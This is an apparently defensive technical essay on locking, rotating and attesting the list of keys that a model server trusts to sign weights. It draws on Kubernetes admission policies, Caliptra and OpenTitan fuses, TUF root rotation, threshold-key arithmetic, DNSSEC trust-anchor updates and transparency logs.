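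However, anyone who can write to this directory can change the policies without waiting for a restart. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, the API server watches the files while it runs and by default also checks them once a minute, in case it missed a change. It validates an edited set of files, then replaces the old set all at once. If the new files are invalid, it keeps the old policies and logs an error.

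The designers chose this approach so that operators can fix a policy that blocks something essential. The operator corrects the file and the server reloads it, without sending a request that the policy could block. With a strict startup lock, the operator would have to restart the API server to make the same repair. The approach also moves control from people with rights in the cluster to the usually smaller group with access to the server's disk.

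Users can sometimes get past that boundary. One of the sample policies bans privileged containers, which have nearly full access to the machine they run on, but exempts the namespace `kube-system`, where Kubernetes keeps its own components. A user who can create containers in that namespace and run them on the API server's machine could mount the policy directory and edit its files. Banning privileged containers everywhere would not be enough, because an ordinary container running as root can often write to a host directory that its specification mounts. The operator would also have to forbid those mounts or keep other workloads off the machine. According to the announcement, operators can also supply the files through a mounted ConfigMap, in which case anyone who can edit the ConfigMap can edit the policies.

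A webhook file contains the address of the checking service and the certificate that identifies it. The file guarantees that the API server consults the service, but the list of trusted signers usually stays inside the service or in a cluster object that the service reads, so the list has to be locked separately. If the list is a cluster object, a second disk policy could refuse changes to it.

The webhook also has a setting that controls whether requests go through when the service doesn't answer. Kubernetes suggests letting them through during the initial rollout. If an operator forgets to change the setting afterward, an attacker can bypass the signature check simply by taking the service offline.

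A cluster with several API servers needs a copy of the files on each, and Kubernetes does not synchronize the copies. Each server publishes a hash of its current policies, so an operator can compare the hashes and notice if one server differs. The same comparison would have exposed the three compromised model servers in the previous section's example. However, a server under the attacker's full control could publish a false hash.

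The feature has developed quickly since May. It was off by default in version 1.36. *Kubernetes v1.37* (Sharma, Tineo and colleagues, 2026) reported that it reached beta on 26 August, and the design calls for beta versions to enable it by default. Even then, nothing changes in a cluster until an operator names a directory. Version 1.37 is still the current release, with 1.38 due on 16 December (Last Week in Kubernetes Development, *Week Ending November 29, 2026*, 2026). Before declaring the feature stable, the developers want feedback from at least two production users and two releases of stable production use. There is little public experience to judge it by. Companies that rent a managed cluster generally can't set the API server's startup options, so whether they can use the feature depends on their provider.

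Kubernetes has an older option that resembles a write-once list but still allows replacement. A user can mark a ConfigMap, the standard object for storing settings, as immutable. The API server then rejects every change to its contents, and nobody can remove the mark. But anyone with the right permissions can delete the object and create another with the same name and different contents. Containers that are already running generally keep the old settings, while new ones get the new settings. The option is meant to prevent accidental edits and reduce load on the API server, and it does both. To use it as a security lock, an operator would also need an admission policy that rejects requests to delete the object.

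### Caliptra: copy, lock, read back

A lock built into a chip keeps out any attacker who can use only software. Caliptra is an open design for a small security block inside data-centre chips, including processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators. The specification from the open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance (2024) lists AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors, and describes the block as committed for inclusion in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips.

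Fuses are tiny links that a manufacturer can burn once, and a chip's permanent values sit in them. Other circuits don't read the fuses directly. When the chip starts, a small processor copies the values into registers, and the circuits use the copies, so an attacker who altered a copy would not need to alter a fuse. CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* deals with this for one signer list, the set of keys that can unlock debugging on a finished chip. The small processor runs code from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. With the detail stripped out, the code does this:

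1. It reads eight key hashes, of 48 bytes each, from the fuses.
2. It writes them to registers that other components on the chip's internal bus can also write to.
3. It sets two lock bits, which make the registers read-only.
4. It reads the lock bits back to confirm that both are set.
5. It reads the eight hashes back from the registers and compares them with the fuse values.
6. If any value differs, it reports a fatal error and halts.

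Suppose a hostile component on the bus overwrites the hash H1 with H2, the hash of the attacker's key, just after step 2. Step 3 then locks in the wrong value. Step 5 finds that H2 doesn't match the H1 in the fuses, and the chip stops before it loads any firmware. The previous section recommended the same order for a model server, locking the list before checking it. Testing the lock bits in step 4 matters just as much, because if the lock failed, a correct list would pass step 5 but could still be changed afterward.

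Few components are running that early, so such an attack is probably unlikely, but the consequences would be serious. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, opening debug on a production chip gives access to both Caliptra's core and the processor that starts the system. Caliptra erases its secrets before it opens the debug port, but anyone using the port has direct control of the processors that check firmware. By comparison, the check takes only a few register reads at each start. However, it also lets a hostile component keep the machine down by overwriting the hash at every start.

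The read-back covers the debug keys and some access settings, but not the hash of the keys that sign firmware. That hash goes into a different set of registers, and the hardware ignores any write to them after the lock. If a chip's maker wants a US government cryptographic certification, CHIPS Alliance requires a dedicated circuit to copy the hash so that no other component can access it on the way. Caliptra also includes the hash in its attestation, a signed statement of what the chip is running, so a remote party could detect an incorrect hash.

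Caliptra has two kinds of reset. A warm reset restarts the processors while the power stays on, and a cold reset starts from no power. One of the lock bits in step 3 clears at every warm reset, and the ROM must then set it again and confirm that it is set. The other protects the key hashes and lasts until the next cold reset. If it cleared at a warm reset, an attacker who could restart the processors would get a new chance to overwrite the hashes each time. Instead, the attacker has to cause a power cycle and then get past the ROM's checks.

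Caliptra can also replace its running firmware without a restart, because cloud operators dislike restarts. During such an update, the ROM requires the owner's key hash and the choice of vendor key to stay the same as at the last cold start. A model server could work the same way, accepting new signed files at any time but changing the list of trusted signers only at a restart.

Caliptra firmware needs two signatures, one from the chip's vendor and one from its owner. If the fuses hold a hash of the owner's keys, Caliptra rejects any other owner. If those fuses are blank, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware image at cold start and holds it until the next one. An attacker would still need a vendor-signed image, but could sign it as the owner with their own key, which would then stay locked in for as long as the power stays on.

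The design gives limited protection against physical attackers. The specification strongly recommends countermeasures against someone who disturbs the power supply or clock to make the processor skip an instruction, but it doesn't cover attackers who open the chip's package. The ROM also cannot be patched, so a mistake in the copying code would stay in every chip made with it.

### Fuses, flash and security modules

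Fuses, unlike registers, keep their contents when a chip loses power. Caliptra needs only a small number of them for a long list of signers because it stores one 384-bit hash instead of the list itself. The hash covers a table of up to four conventional keys, plus either 32 or four keys (depending on the scheme) that should withstand quantum computers. The table ships with the firmware, and the ROM rejects the table if its hash doesn't match the one in the fuses. The reference layout in the provisioning guide has room for 16 such hashes, which the manufacturer writes before the chip enters production.

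The manufacturer then writes a checksum to that section of the fuses, which blocks further changes for the life of the device. A separate section stays open so that the chip's owner can burn revocation bits for individual keys. Once the chip leaves the factory, keys can therefore be removed from the list but not added. An attacker who could burn revocation bits could permanently disable the chip, so the Caliptra specification requires chip makers to control who may burn them.

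OpenTitan, the open security-chip design whose firmware check appeared earlier, splits its storage in the same way. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes an area of one-time-programmable memory where the factory can store up to four conventional and four quantum-resistant keys, and which it locks. The lock is needed because somebody could later burn any bits left unburned. An attacker probably couldn't produce a key of their choice this way, but they might be able to turn a sound key into a weaker one that still passes the memory's error check.

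A second area in OpenTitan records whether each key is blank, provisioned or revoked, and it stays unlocked so that the owner can revoke a key in the field. The encoding lets a key move only forward through those states. Early startup code has to block writes to this area before the owner's software runs, because malicious software at that stage could otherwise revoke every key and make the chip unusable.

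Cheaper controllers often keep the list of trusted signers' keys in flash memory, which software can normally rewrite. Microchip advises locking that region of flash as early in startup as possible, so that it can't be written to until the next reset. It warns that application firmware can change the keys if the startup code configures the region incorrectly. If the application doesn't need the keys, the chip can reserve the region for the startup code.

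Most servers also contain a TPM, a standard security module with a small amount of storage. Software writes a value to one of the TPM's storage slots and then issues a write-lock command. Depending on how the slot was defined, the lock lasts until the next restart or for as long as the slot exists. Because space is limited, a model server would store a hash of its list there and check the list against it at startup. An ordinary slot has the same weakness as the immutable ConfigMap, because anyone with the TPM's owner password can delete the slot and create another with a new value. The TPM also can't make the server check the hash, so an attacker who can replace the verifier can bypass the TPM.

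### From the chip up to the model server

The lists in Caliptra and OpenTitan identify the signers of firmware. Neither contains K1, the model supplier's key, and a fused chip will run a server whose signer list includes K2. To extend the chip's protection to the server's list, the operator has to continue the chain of startup checks past the firmware, until the kernel checks a read-only disk image that contains the model server and its list. Linux can do this last step with dm-verity, which checks each disk block against a tree of hashes as the block is read.

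With that chain in place, if someone with write access to the files adds K2 to the stored list, the server gets a read error and does not accept K2 as a signer. An attacker with root rights can still alter the running server's memory, but the change disappears when the server restarts from the checked image. The operator therefore needs one lock on what the machine starts from and another on what the running program holds. A gap anywhere in the chain cancels the protection that the links below it provide. The most likely gap is near the top, where the model server reads its list from an ordinary shared folder because someone wanted to update the list without building a new disk image.

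Few companies control every layer. A company that rents machines usually chooses the container and perhaps the cluster's policies, while the cloud provider chooses the kernel and the chip's maker burns the fuses. The company's own locks constrain attackers who come in through its software, but they do very little against the provider's administrators, who control the layers underneath.

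## The case for trust roots that can be replaced under strict rules

A locked list serves its operator well as long as none of its keys is compromised. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) studied software updaters, the programs that fetch and install new versions of other programs, on the assumption that an attacker already held at least one key the updater trusted. In the systems it examined, one stolen key was usually enough to make users install malicious software, and many projects had no secure way to tell users to stop trusting that key. After an intruder broke into its signing server in 2008, the Linux project Fedora delivered a replacement key in a package signed with the old one, so a thief with the old key could have sent out a replacement in the same way.

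On this view, every key will eventually be lost, stolen or outdated. The safe design is therefore a trust root that can be changed, but only through a procedure that a thief with one or two keys cannot complete.

### Why keys need successors

A key may never be lost or stolen, but its signature scheme will almost certainly weaken as methods of attack improve. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes work to let Sigstore's users change the algorithm they sign with. The verifier reads the algorithm from its configuration, never from the data it is checking, so an attacker can't use that data to select a weak one. The algorithm setting therefore needs protection along with the signer list. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) compares three ways to add signatures that should withstand quantum computers.

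Keys for new signature schemes can also take up much more space. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* lists one quantum-resistant public key at 2,592 bytes, compared with 133 for a strong conventional key. A chip with space for a list of the old keys may not have enough for the new ones, unless its designers stored hashes of the keys instead, as Caliptra's did.

In *SSL And The Future Of Authenticity*, Marlinspike (2011) gave a different reason for wanting roots that can change. He argued that a web user who stops trusting a certificate authority can delete its certificate, but a large share of secure sites will then stop working. In practice, users can't drop the authority, so it has little incentive to deserve their trust. Marlinspike called the missing property "trust agility", meaning that users can easily revise a decision to trust someone at any time, and that each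 user, not the owner of a website, decides whom to trust.

A startup lock does fairly well by this standard, because the operator of a model server picks the suppliers and can drop one at the next restart. Keys burned into fuses do badly. Most designs for replaceable roots also meet only part of the standard, because the current keyholders choose their own successors and the user has no vote. Marlinspike made this complaint about DNSSEC, the system of signatures for internet names, because no browser maker could remove the company that controls .com. The procedures below mostly replace an organisation's keys, which is a narrower aim than replacing the organisation.

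### How The Update Framework changes its root

Samuel and colleagues turned their principles into The Update Framework (TUF), which Sigstore now uses to distribute its own trust root. TUF divides signing among four roles. The targets role signs the hashes of the files users want. The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of TUF's own files, and the timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest. The root role signs a file called root.json, which lists the keys for all four roles, including the root, and the number of signatures each role needs.

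This division lets an operator guard each key according to the damage its theft would do. A timestamp key has to sign often, so it usually sits on a networked server, where attackers are most likely to reach it, but that key alone only lets them hide new releases. An attacker who wants a malicious file accepted needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys together, or enough root keys to replace them. The root keys sign rarely and can stay offline.

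The specification of The Update Framework sets out exactly how a client, the program that does the checking, moves from the root version it already trusts, version N, to a new one. The first version the client trusts comes with the software.

1. It asks for version N+1 and no other. If there is none, it goes to step 5.
2. It checks that enough of the keys in version N have signed the new file, and that enough of the keys in version N+1 have signed it too. Each version sets its own threshold, and each key counts only once towards it.
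3. It checks that the version number inside the file is exactly N+1.
4. It saves the new root to disk, treats it as the trusted one, and returns to step 1.
5. When it runs out of newer versions, it checks that the last one has not expired. If it has, the client stops and reports a possible attack.

Let K and t be the old root's keys and threshold, K′ and t′ the new root's, and S the set of keys with valid signatures on the new file. The client accepts the change only if the version rises by exactly one, |S ∩ K| ≥ t and |S ∩ K′| ≥ t′. If version 1 has a threshold of two and version 2 a threshold of three, version 2 needs signatures from at least two of version 1's keys and at least three of its own. A holder whose key is in both versions counts towards both totals, so replacing one of five holders under a three-of-five rule can take as few as three signatures.

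The old keys' signatures keep outsiders from appointing themselves. The new keys' signatures guard against an accident by showing that enough of the new holders have working private keys to make the next change. Because machines move one version at a time, one that has been switched off for two years can still follow the chain to the current root, even through intermediate roots that have expired.

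The expiry check limits a freeze attack, in which someone who controls the download server withholds a new root so that clients keep trusting keys the owner has removed. The attacker doesn't need any keys for this. The check is a weak limit because operators set root files to expire late, so that they rarely have to use the root keys. In a repository that Thomson Reuters (2026) runs, the root file in force on 9 June had almost a year left before it expired, while the timestamp file had a week.

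A draft change to the specification from March (The Update Framework, 2026) would have operators replace the timestamp keys whenever they issue a new root. If an attacker then hides version 8 of the root from a server that holds version 7, the server can't verify any timestamp signed with the new key. The last timestamp it can verify expires within days, so the server stops and somebody investigates. This protection fails if the attacker has also stolen the old timestamp key, because they can keep signing new timestamps that a server on version 7 will accept.

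### The arithmetic of a threshold

Sigstore's root has five keyholders, and Sigstore requires three of them to sign a change. Suppose that over some period a thief has a 0.05 chance of stealing each key, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that the thief gets three or more is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about one in 860. With a single root key it would be one in 20.

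Requiring more signatures would further reduce the risk of theft, but holders also lose keys. In the table, each of the five is also assumed to have a 0.05 chance of losing their key.

| Signatures required, out of five | Chance that a thief can change the root | Chance that the owner no longer can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.0000003 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.00003 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.023 |
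| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.23 |

Three of five is the balanced choice if loss and theft are equally likely and equally bad. An owner with another trusted way to reach every machine might reasonably accept a higher risk of loss.

All these figures hold only if each key is stolen independently of the others, which is often not the case. If three of the five keys are on one server, and a thief has a 0.05 chance of breaking into it, the chance of losing control of the root goes back to 0.05 and the other two keys add no protection. Samuel and colleagues warn small organisations that keys stored together have "the security properties of a single key".

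Ronin, a network that moves cryptocurrency for the game Axie Infinity, lost 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-pegged tokens in this way in March 2022. Its keys approved payments and were not a trust root, but the threshold worked on the same principle. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, the attacker got control of four validators run by one company, Sky Mavis, and a fifth that belonged to Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game. Forta's *DeFi targeted by State Sponsored Adversaries* traces the fifth key to a connection that had been open since November 2021 to help with heavy traffic.

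If nine keys are independent and each has a 0.05 chance of being stolen, the probability that a thief gets at least five is about 0.00003. If four of the nine are always stolen together, the probability rises to about 0.011, some 340 times higher. If a break-in at one company also gives access to the fifth, the probability is 0.05. Ronin's owners noticed the theft after six days, when a user couldn't withdraw money, and Fortune (2022) reported that they would raise the threshold to eight of nine. The higher threshold would have forced the attacker to compromise three more validators, but it also means that losing two keys stops every withdrawal. Moving the four keys to separate companies would have addressed the weakness more directly.

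Sigstore's founders took more care to keep their keys separate. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) describes five holders from different companies and regions, who made their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream. But all five use the same brand of token, so one flaw in its design could expose every key. Samuel and colleagues recommend varying the types of key and the software that generates them. They also treat an attacker who can get any file signed as equivalent to one who has stolen the key. Storing keys separately doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because a false but convincing request could persuade three honest holders to sign the same bad root.

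### The 30-day wait for DNS keys

The internet's naming system (DNS) uses a delay as its obstacle to replacing trust roots. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, check DNSSEC signatures against a short list of these roots. Nobody could update every resolver by hand, so *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007), which engineers usually call RFC 5011, defined a way for resolvers to update themselves.

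The owner of a name publishes a set of keys and signs the whole set. When a resolver sees a new key in a set signed by a key it already trusts, it starts a timer for 30 days, or for as long as the records can be cached, if that is longer. It fetches the set again at least every 15 days. If it sees a validly signed set without the new key, it cancels the timer and starts a new one if the key reappears. After the timer ends, the resolver must see the key in one more validly signed set before trusting it. A key can be revoked only by its own signature, and the resolver then stops trusting it immediately and permanently.

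Suppose the owner has keys A and B, and a thief steals B. The thief wants to add a new key, C, and remove A. Publishing a set without A doesn't remove it, because resolvers keep trusting a key that is missing from the set, and revoking A requires A's private key. Resolvers wait 30 days before trusting C, and the owner's next genuine set cancels the timer because it doesn't include C. Once the owner notices the theft and revokes B, resolvers also drop C, since only B had signed for it. The owner can recover as long as the thief doesn't have every key, and StJohns suggests keeping a stand-by key in a safe for that purpose.

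The wait keeps the thief from gaining a lasting place on the list, but the thief can still use B in the meantime, because resolvers accept data that traces back to any one trusted key. With five keys, each with the same 0.05 chance of theft, the probability that somebody can forge data is 0.23, while the probability that the owner can no longer recover is 0.0000003. Under a three-of-five rule, both probabilities are 0.0012. RFC 5011 therefore protects the owner's ability to recover much better than it protects users before the recovery.

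There are two smaller gaps. A thief who controls one resolver's connection can hide the owner's real key sets from that resolver for the full 30 days. An owner who has lost a private key can't revoke it, because only that key can sign the revocation.

A model server could adopt the 30-day waiting period with little difficulty, since suppliers usually announce a new key well in advance. It would need a stand-by key already on the list for emergencies, when the wait would be far too long.

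### OpenTitan's locked and unlocked states

OpenTitan has a replaceable trust root in hardware. The factory locks the chip maker's keys, but the owner's keys are stored in flash memory, and early startup code called ROM_EXT controls who may replace them. This lets a company sell a used server and give the buyer control of its security chip.

In the design that OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes, a chip in the locked state runs its owner's code and refuses new owners. A transfer goes as follows:

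1. The current owner wipes any secrets from the chip and signs an unlock command. The command includes a random number specific to that chip and that period of ownership, so nobody can reuse it elsewhere or after a later sale.
2. The chip restarts, checks the signature and enters the unlocked state. Its attestation now reports that it is unlocked instead of naming an owner.
3. The new owner sends their public keys to the old owner, who signs them. The chip maker can also do this.
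4. At another restart, the chip checks that signature and stores the new keys beside the old ones.
5. The chip tries to start the new owner's code. If the code passes its signature check, the chip disables the old keys and locks itself again.

The chip keeps the old keys until the new code starts, so a typing error can't leave it without a usable owner. The new keys' signatures in TUF serve the same purpose. The maker can approve a new owner but can't unlock a locked chip, so a thief who steals the maker's approval key can't seize chips in service. A thief with the maker's firmware key is more dangerous, because they could sign a version of ROM_EXT that ignores these rules.

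A newer OpenTitan draft splits the unlocked state into three. The chip accepts new settings or keys only from its current owner in the first, from one named successor in the second, and from anybody in the third. The third state is useful for resale but risky in transit, because whoever has the chip can claim it.

The draft also divides the owner's authority among three keys: an owner key that signs the configuration, an unlock key that opens the chip to a change of configuration, and an activate key that completes the change. The owner key can stay offline, and its use can require approval from several people. In the most permissive mode, a thief with only the unlock key can take over the chip by opening it to anybody and then installing themselves as the new owner. In a stricter mode, the unlock key opens the chip only to its current owner, so the thief would also need the owner key to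 sign a configuration. An owner can also forbid unlocking entirely. The chip then accepts a new configuration only if the same owner signed it and its version number is higher. The earlier design has an option to fix the owner at manufacture, for buyers who never intend to sell.

### The update path as a target

Supporters of locks reply that attackers can target the update path. A TUF client saves each new root, with its list of trusted signers, to a writable file and starts from that copy next time. The file writer from the earlier tables can replace that copy with their own root without the real key holders' signatures, because the client checks signatures on updates to the root but trusts the copy it starts from.

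An operator can fix this by keeping the first root in a read-only image and following the chain from there at every start. The operator must then guard old keys, because anyone who collects enough of the first root's keys, even years after their retirement, can sign a false second version. Putting a recent root into each new image shortens the time that old keys need guarding.

A replaceable root also lets a thief do more damage. Someone who steals the only key on a locked list can sign bad files, but the list stays the same and the operator can correct it at a restart. Someone who steals enough TUF root keys to meet the signing threshold can issue a new root that lists only their own keys. Clients will then reject the real owner's next root, because the keys they now trust haven't signed it. Samuel and colleagues accept that the owner can't reliably recover from this without another trusted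 channel to every client.

Complicated rules are also easy to get wrong. Hardaker and Kumari (2018), in *Security Considerations for RFC5011 Publishers*, asked five DNSSEC experts how long an owner should wait before signing only with a new key, and all five gave an insecure answer. This is a small sample, but a bad result for a standard that was then eleven years old.

In their example, an owner publishes a new key on day 0, using signatures that last ten days. On day 5, an attacker sends one resolver a copy of the key set from the day before the change. The copy's signature is still valid and the new key isn't in it, so the resolver cancels its timer for accepting that key. It sees the new key again on day 10 and restarts the timer. The owner waits 35 days and switches to the new key on day 36, when the resolver's timer has reached only 26 days. The resolver then rejects everything under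 the owner's name until an administrator repairs it. The attacker causes this outage without stealing a key or forging any data, by exploiting the same reset rule that keeps a thief's key off the list.

Some owners also require only one signature for the root. Thomson Reuters' repository has a single root signer, who also signs the targets file. The Foundries.io device-software tool described in *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold* requires one signature for the root by default but two for production updates. These users still get TUF's version numbers and expiry dates, but anyone who steals a root key can replace the root.

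These are good objections to careless update paths, but they are less convincing as an argument for locks, because a startup lock has an update path too. The operator edits a file and restarts the server, and in many companies one administrator can do both. A root is harder to change if any change needs signatures from three separate organisations. Only a permanent lock removes the update path, and its owner then has no remedy if the key fails.

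### A locked root above changeable keys

Locking the root and letting the keys beneath it change combines the two positions. Suppose the model server's read-only image contains five root public keys and a rule requiring signatures from at least three of them. K1, the supplier's key, moves into a separate signed list with a version number and an expiry date. Before loading a model, the server checks that the list has the required signatures, that its version is no lower than the last one the server accepted, and that it hasn't expired. The server uses K1 to check the model only if the list passes all three checks.

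| Event | Lock on the list that holds K1 | Lock on the root keys only |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces K1 | The operator edits the list and restarts every server | Three holders sign a new list, and running servers adopt it |
| K1 leaks | Each server accepts the thief's files until it restarts | Each server accepts them until a new list arrives, or until the old one expires if the attacker blocks delivery |
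| An attacker adds K2 to the stored list | K2 counts from the next restart, unless validation catches it | The signatures no longer match, and the server rejects the list |
| A thief obtains three root keys | Does not arise | The thief can add signers on every running server |
| Nobody renews the list | Nothing changes | The list expires, and servers stop loading models |

The server should check the signatures on the list every time it loads a model, not just when the list arrives. Otherwise an in-process attacker could add K2 to the copy in memory. The extra check takes almost no time compared with hashing the weights. To prevent rollback, the server also needs a protected place to record the highest version it has seen.

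Operators already have a practical reason to want this arrangement. Petrov (2026), describing a private Sigstore installation for Kubernetes, found it inconvenient to copy the file of trusted keys to every environment by hand and used TUF to distribute it instead. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* describes a similar file that lets keys rotate without an update to the signing tool. Neither system locks the root on the machine, so an operator who also wants that protection has to add it.

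Designers disagree about how much the holders of lower keys should be able to do without the root. *Offline Factory TUF Keys* describes Foundries.io's system, in which a customer who loses the key that signs releases can use the offline root key to create another. The Update Framework's *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)* proposes letting the holders of a threshold number of a role's old keys appoint the new ones directly. The root holders would then not need to hold a signing session, but a thief who stole enough keys to meet the threshold could also appoint new ones. For a model supplier that replaces its key once a year, avoiding one signing session seems too small a benefit to justify that risk.

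Microchip's version, for devices with no network connection, follows the same rule as the fuses in Caliptra and OpenTitan. The device can revoke a leaked key and switch to the next one, but nobody can add a key, so the device has only as many replacements as the manufacturer planned for. The owner also has to store the spare private keys separately from the one in use, or an attacker could steal them all in a single break-in.

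## The case for recording and proving every change

The operator of a model server may know that its list of trusted signers is locked, or that three of five keyholders approved the last change to it, but a customer who sends the server confidential documents can't tell. The server gives the same answers whether the list is locked in memory or open, so the customer can't use them to find out whether the operator added another signer last night.

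Three groups of designers have responded to this kind of problem by requiring publication. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, under which browsers reject a website's certificate unless public logs have accepted it. Sigstore's designers applied the idea to signatures on software, and Apple applied it to the software behind Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. All three groups believe that people who rely on a system should be able to check what it is doing, and that its operator should not be able to change it secretly.

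Locking the list of trusted signers does little against the operator's own changes, because the operator releases them through the official route with valid signatures. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 introduction to its service of that name, a new version of an ordinary cloud AI service could start logging users' data by accident, and outside researchers would have no way to detect it.

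### How a machine proves its configuration

Attestation, the signed statement from hardware about what a machine is running, typically takes five steps:

1. As the machine starts, each stage hashes the next piece of code or configuration before handing over to it. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The stage adds the measurement to a protected register. Software can't set the register directly. It can only submit a measurement m, and the hardware then replaces the old value R with hash(R, m).
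3. Later, a remote party that wants to use the machine sends it a random number.
4. The hardware signs the register's value and the random number with a private key that ordinary software can't read. Because the number is new, an attacker can't reuse an old statement.
5. The remote party checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the value with the one it expects. It sends its data only if both are right.

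Suppose the startup code measures the trusted-signer list last, when the register holds R0. With the proper list, {K1}, the register ends at hash(R0, hash({K1})). If an attacker has added K2, it ends at hash(R0, hash({K1, K2})) instead. The attacker can submit more measurements, but finding one that restores the expected value would require breaking the hash function.

Step 5 depends on two more lists, one of the chip makers whose certificates the remote party accepts and one of the values it expects. Anyone who can edit those lists can make a compromised server pass. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a multi-service system that addresses this by measuring the lists too. Each service connects through a proxy with a fixed configuration, which includes the expected measurements and the public key of the log that the services trust. The proxies compare hashes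 of this configuration over a connection protected by attestation. If an attacker swaps the log's key in one proxy, that proxy's hash no longer matches the others.

In the same system, attestation covers the image each virtual machine starts from, the containers it may run, their startup commands and the storage they mount. Covering the commands is useful because a command can contain a signer list, as it does when users verify IBM's Granite models. Measuring a mount is probably less useful because it identifies the storage volume but not the files on it. An operator who keeps the signer list on a mounted volume would have to measure the list separately.

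The remote party also has to know that its data will go to the machine that produced the statement. Otherwise an attacker could forward a genuine statement from a trustworthy machine and receive the data on another. In many cloud services, a gateway ends the client's encrypted connection before the request reaches the protected machine, as *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes. The request then needs a second layer of encryption that only the protected machine can remove.

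### Caliptra's certificates

Caliptra, the security block for data-centre chips, puts its measurements into certificates. When the chip starts, Caliptra's read-only code creates a key pair for the first firmware it loads and issues a certificate for that key pair. One field in the certificate is a hash of about ten settings. According to CHIPS Alliance, these include whether the debug port is locked, whether rollback protection is off, and the hashes of the vendor's and the owner's signing keys. If an attacker replaces either signer's key, the field changes.

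The new key pair also depends on the owner's key, so replacing that key changes both the chip's identity and its measurement. This helps with chips whose owner fuses are blank, where the lock would protect an attacker's key as firmly as the real one. A remote party that checked the certificate would see the change.

A measurement taken at startup would go out of date whenever Caliptra updated its firmware without a restart, so the chip keeps two kinds of register. One holds only the current measurements, while the other accumulates every measurement since the last cold start. Suppose one chip has moved from firmware A to B to C and another went straight from A to C. They have the same current value but different cumulative values. If researchers later find a flaw in B, the owner can tell which chips ran it by replaying each chip's list of updates and checking that it produces the chip's cumulative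 value. The list can be stored anywhere, because an altered list would produce a different value.

A model server could treat its signer list in the same way. If an administrator added K2 at noon, loaded a bad model and removed K2 at one o'clock, the cumulative value would still reflect those changes to the list even though the current value was back to normal. This works only if the code that changes the list also records the change, and an attacker who writes directly to the server's memory would skip that step.

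All of this depends on the chip's own private key. CHIPS Alliance considers an attacker who copies the chip's secret before delivery and later uses it to impersonate the chip. To guard against this, the owner can have the chip burn fresh random data into spare fuses when it arrives. The chip then derives a second identity that the attacker can't reproduce, and the owner trusts only that identity from then on.

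### Logs that an operator cannot quietly edit

Attestation compares a machine's measured state with an expected value that someone has to publish. If the operator can give one value to customers and another to auditors, or rewrite last month's, the comparison proves little. A transparency log is a public record whose keeper can add entries but can't remove or alter them without detection.

Most such logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. With four entries whose hashes are h1 to h4, the log computes a = hash(h1, h2), b = hash(h3, h4) and r = hash(a, b), and signs r, the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, it supplies h4 and a. The verifier computes h3 from the entry, then b, then r, and compares r with the signed root. Even in a log with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries,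 unchanged and in the same order.

A dishonest log keeper could still maintain two logs and show the one with the bad entry only to the victim. Each log would pass every check on its own. To catch this, independent parties have to collect signed roots from different places and compare them.

The model server's operator would publish a hash of each version of the signer list in a public log, and the server would refuse any version without proof that its hash was in the log. An attacker who wanted to add K2 would have to publish a hash of the altered list there too. The log wouldn't prevent the change, since it can contain bad entries as well as good ones, and it is useful only if somebody reads it.

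Sigstore keeps a log like this, called Rekor, for signatures. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes using it for agent cards, documents that AI agents exchange to introduce themselves. The automated system that builds a card signs it with a short-lived Sigstore certificate, records the signature and certificate in Rekor, and discards the private key. Before accepting a signed card, the software that manages the agents checks the signature, the log entry, and whether the signer is the expected build process from the expected code repository.

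The name of the expected signer is a setting, and the operator can override it for individual cards. Anyone with access to those settings can name a different signer, so the trusted-signer list is as exposed here as in the earlier examples. Red Hat's software also accepts cards with no Sigstore signature, even in its enforcing mode, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An attacker who can replace a card can therefore leave the signature off.

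Logs offer some protection against key theft, which a lock on the list can't stop. If the server accepts only signatures that appear in a log, someone who steals K1 has to publish an entry for the altered weights. The supplier knows which releases are its own, so it can spot the extra entry. How long the thief has depends on how often the supplier checks the log and how quickly it can warn its customers.

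Ordinary audit records can do part of this job where no public log exists. MITRE's *Detection of Trust Relationship Modifications in Domain or Tenant Policies* (2025) lists the events, such as "Add federated identity provider", that show a change to the identity systems a Microsoft cloud account trusts. It recommends flagging changes by accounts that rarely make them and changes soon followed by a federated login. Storm-0501's intrusion would probably have matched this pattern, since the group added its own domain and then used it to create login tokens. But an intruder with the highest administrative role may be able to switch off or delete such records, so the operator needs a copy that the role can't reach.

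### How Private Cloud Compute uses both

Apple's devices enforce the logging requirement themselves. When a phone has a request for PCC, Apple's load balancer gives it a small selection of servers likely to be available. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the software releases in Apple's public log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching release can decrypt it, even if others receive it.

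PCC also has a startup lock. Each server can run only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. A separate security processor loads the list, and nobody can change it while the server runs. This keeps the startup measurement accurate, so the phone can use it to check which release the lock is protecting.

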